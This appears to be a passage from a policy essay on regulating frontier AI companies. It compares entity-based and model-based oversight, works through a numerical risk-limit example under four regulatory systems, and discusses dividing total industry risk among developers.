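Some of these difficulties depend on what the reviewer examines. Most AI laws begin with a computing threshold for models. Ball prefers entity-based regulation, which covers the whole company. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan worked on a separate paper about how to decide which companies it should cover.

One reason is that models are hard to define in a rule. Developers update them almost every week, and future models may learn continuously. When companies began training models to reason through problems, some thresholds did not cover the new models, even though they were among the most capable in the world. A company lasts longer than any of its models and can be held responsible for all of them, including those it uses only internally.

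The reviewer could also examine the company more broadly, including how managers respond to warnings, whether the security team can delay a launch, and whether the company uses an unreleased model for tasks that are too dangerous under its own framework. Bank supervisors have this wider view too, but they still missed that German banks' risk models understated risk.

Company size is an imperfect trigger, because a small company could train a dangerous model. Ball accepts that singling out a few companies risks regulatory capture, because the reviewer would deal with the same people for years. A legislature could use both company size and model capability as triggers. The largest developers would then have company-wide duties, and anyone with a sufficiently capable model would need to have it reviewed.

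Entity-based regulation also affects who can review developers. An outside laboratory can test one model in a few weeks, but judging a company takes continuing access to its staff and records. A public regulator with legal powers seems better suited to that, and it could hire private laboratories for individual tests.

### One framework under four systems

Suppose a developer's framework permits it to deploy a model if the yearly chance of an incident that kills 50 people is below 1 in 1,000. This limit is fairly loose. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million as unacceptable for an incident that kills at least 1,000 people. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 0.05 expected deaths a year under the developer's limit, which is 500 times the 0.0001 under the sample.

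Such disasters are too rare for the developer to measure the risk from past accidents, so it has to build an estimate from smaller judgements:

- There is a 20% chance each year that a capable group tries to use the model for an attack.
- The group has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards.
- If it does, there is a 4% chance that the model's help leads to 50 deaths.

The result is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250, which is just within the limit. An outside reviewer accepts the other estimates but thinks an attacker would defeat the safeguards 20% of the time rather than 10%. That doubles the result to 1 in 625, so the model fails.

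In a split system, ministers set the limit and a regulator checks the estimate. If ministers had chosen 1 in 10,000, the developer would have known before training the model that its framework was too weak. If they had chosen 1 in 1,000, the only dispute would have been about the safeguards, and the regulator could have refused permission if it believed the 20% figure. Voters could blame ministers for the limit and the regulator for the estimate.

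The regulator would still have some control over the limit. If it doubled all three figures to be cautious, its estimate would be eight times the developer's. A developer would then need a best estimate below 1 in 8,000 to pass, even though ministers had announced a limit of 1 in 1,000. Ministers would have to specify whether the limit applies to the most likely estimate or to a cautious one.

**A single regulator** chooses both the limit and the method, so it can act quickly and keep the two consistent. It might reject the model at 1 in 625, or relax the limit to 1 in 500 and approve it. If it didn't publish its reasons, outsiders could not tell whether it had changed its mind about the safeguards or about how many deaths to risk.

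Under a publication-only law, the developer publishes its limit of 1 in 1,000, makes its own estimate of 1 in 1,250 and deploys the model. An auditor confirms that the estimate is below the limit. A university researcher might publish the higher estimate, but the state would have no clear ground to intervene unless the developer had misled the public or broken its own framework. The developer could also raise its limit to 1 in 500 for the next model.

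Under Hadfield's proposal, the government sets the limit and the developer hires a licensed private firm to check the estimate. If one firm's method gives 10% for the safeguards and another's gives 20%, the developer has a reason to hire the first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private assessor would instead apply the bill's benefit test, and the developer could usually reject its advice.

| System | Who sets the limit | Whose estimate counts | Likely result |
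|---|---|---|---|
| Split, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Ministers | The regulator's: 1 in 625 | No deployment until the safeguards improve |
| Single regulator | The regulator | The regulator's: 1 in 625 | Depends on the limit it chooses |
| Publication only | The developer | The developer's: 1 in 1,250 | Deployment |
| Private assessor in a regulatory market | Government | The hired firm's: probably 1 in 1,250 | Deployment |

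The government could not tell from results that the private assessor was too lenient. If the true risk were 1 in 625 a year, the model would still have a 98% chance of operating for ten years without such an incident, compared with 99% if the risk were 1 in 1,250. Hadfield's approach relies on government being able to judge outcomes without knowing the best method, which is realistic for driverless cars because they have enough accidents to count. For rare catastrophes, the government would have to examine the assessors' methods, which would require many of the experts it had hoped to do without.

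### Five developers, each within its limit

Suppose five developers adopt the same framework and each operates at its limit, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident per year. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 0.5% a year (1 − 0.999⁵), or 1 in 200, and nearly 5% over ten years.

The risks may not be independent, because the same group might try several models or one new technique might defeat every developer's safeguards. If an attack that succeeded with one model would always succeed with the other four, the yearly chance of an attack would remain 0.1%. The combined figure therefore lies between 0.1% and 0.5%, depending on how much the risks overlap. A mistake shared by all five reviews could raise it further, because each developer's true risk would then be above its limit.

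A reviewer that judged one company at a time could correctly approve all five frameworks without ever considering this total. Reviewing companies instead of models would stop a developer from multiplying its risk by releasing many models, but the total would still grow with the number of developers. With 20 developers at the limit, the yearly chance would be about 2%.

Ball suggests that frontier AI companies may need "macroprudential" supervision, a banking term for watching the safety of the whole system as well as each bank. In AI, this could mean limiting the industry's total risk. If a government accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 in total, it could allow each of five developers about 1 in 5,000. Aircraft engineers similarly divided an acceptable accident rate among 100 possible failures.

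Dividing the risk among competitors is more contentious than dividing it among aircraft parts. If a sixth developer wanted to enter, the government would have to keep it out, accept more risk for everyone, or make the existing five reduce their risk to 1 in 6,000 each. Equal shares might be unfair to a company whose models were more useful than the others'. A private assessor couldn't make these choices for its customers' rivals, and a regulator that made them without instructions from ministers would be deciding who may compete in the industry.
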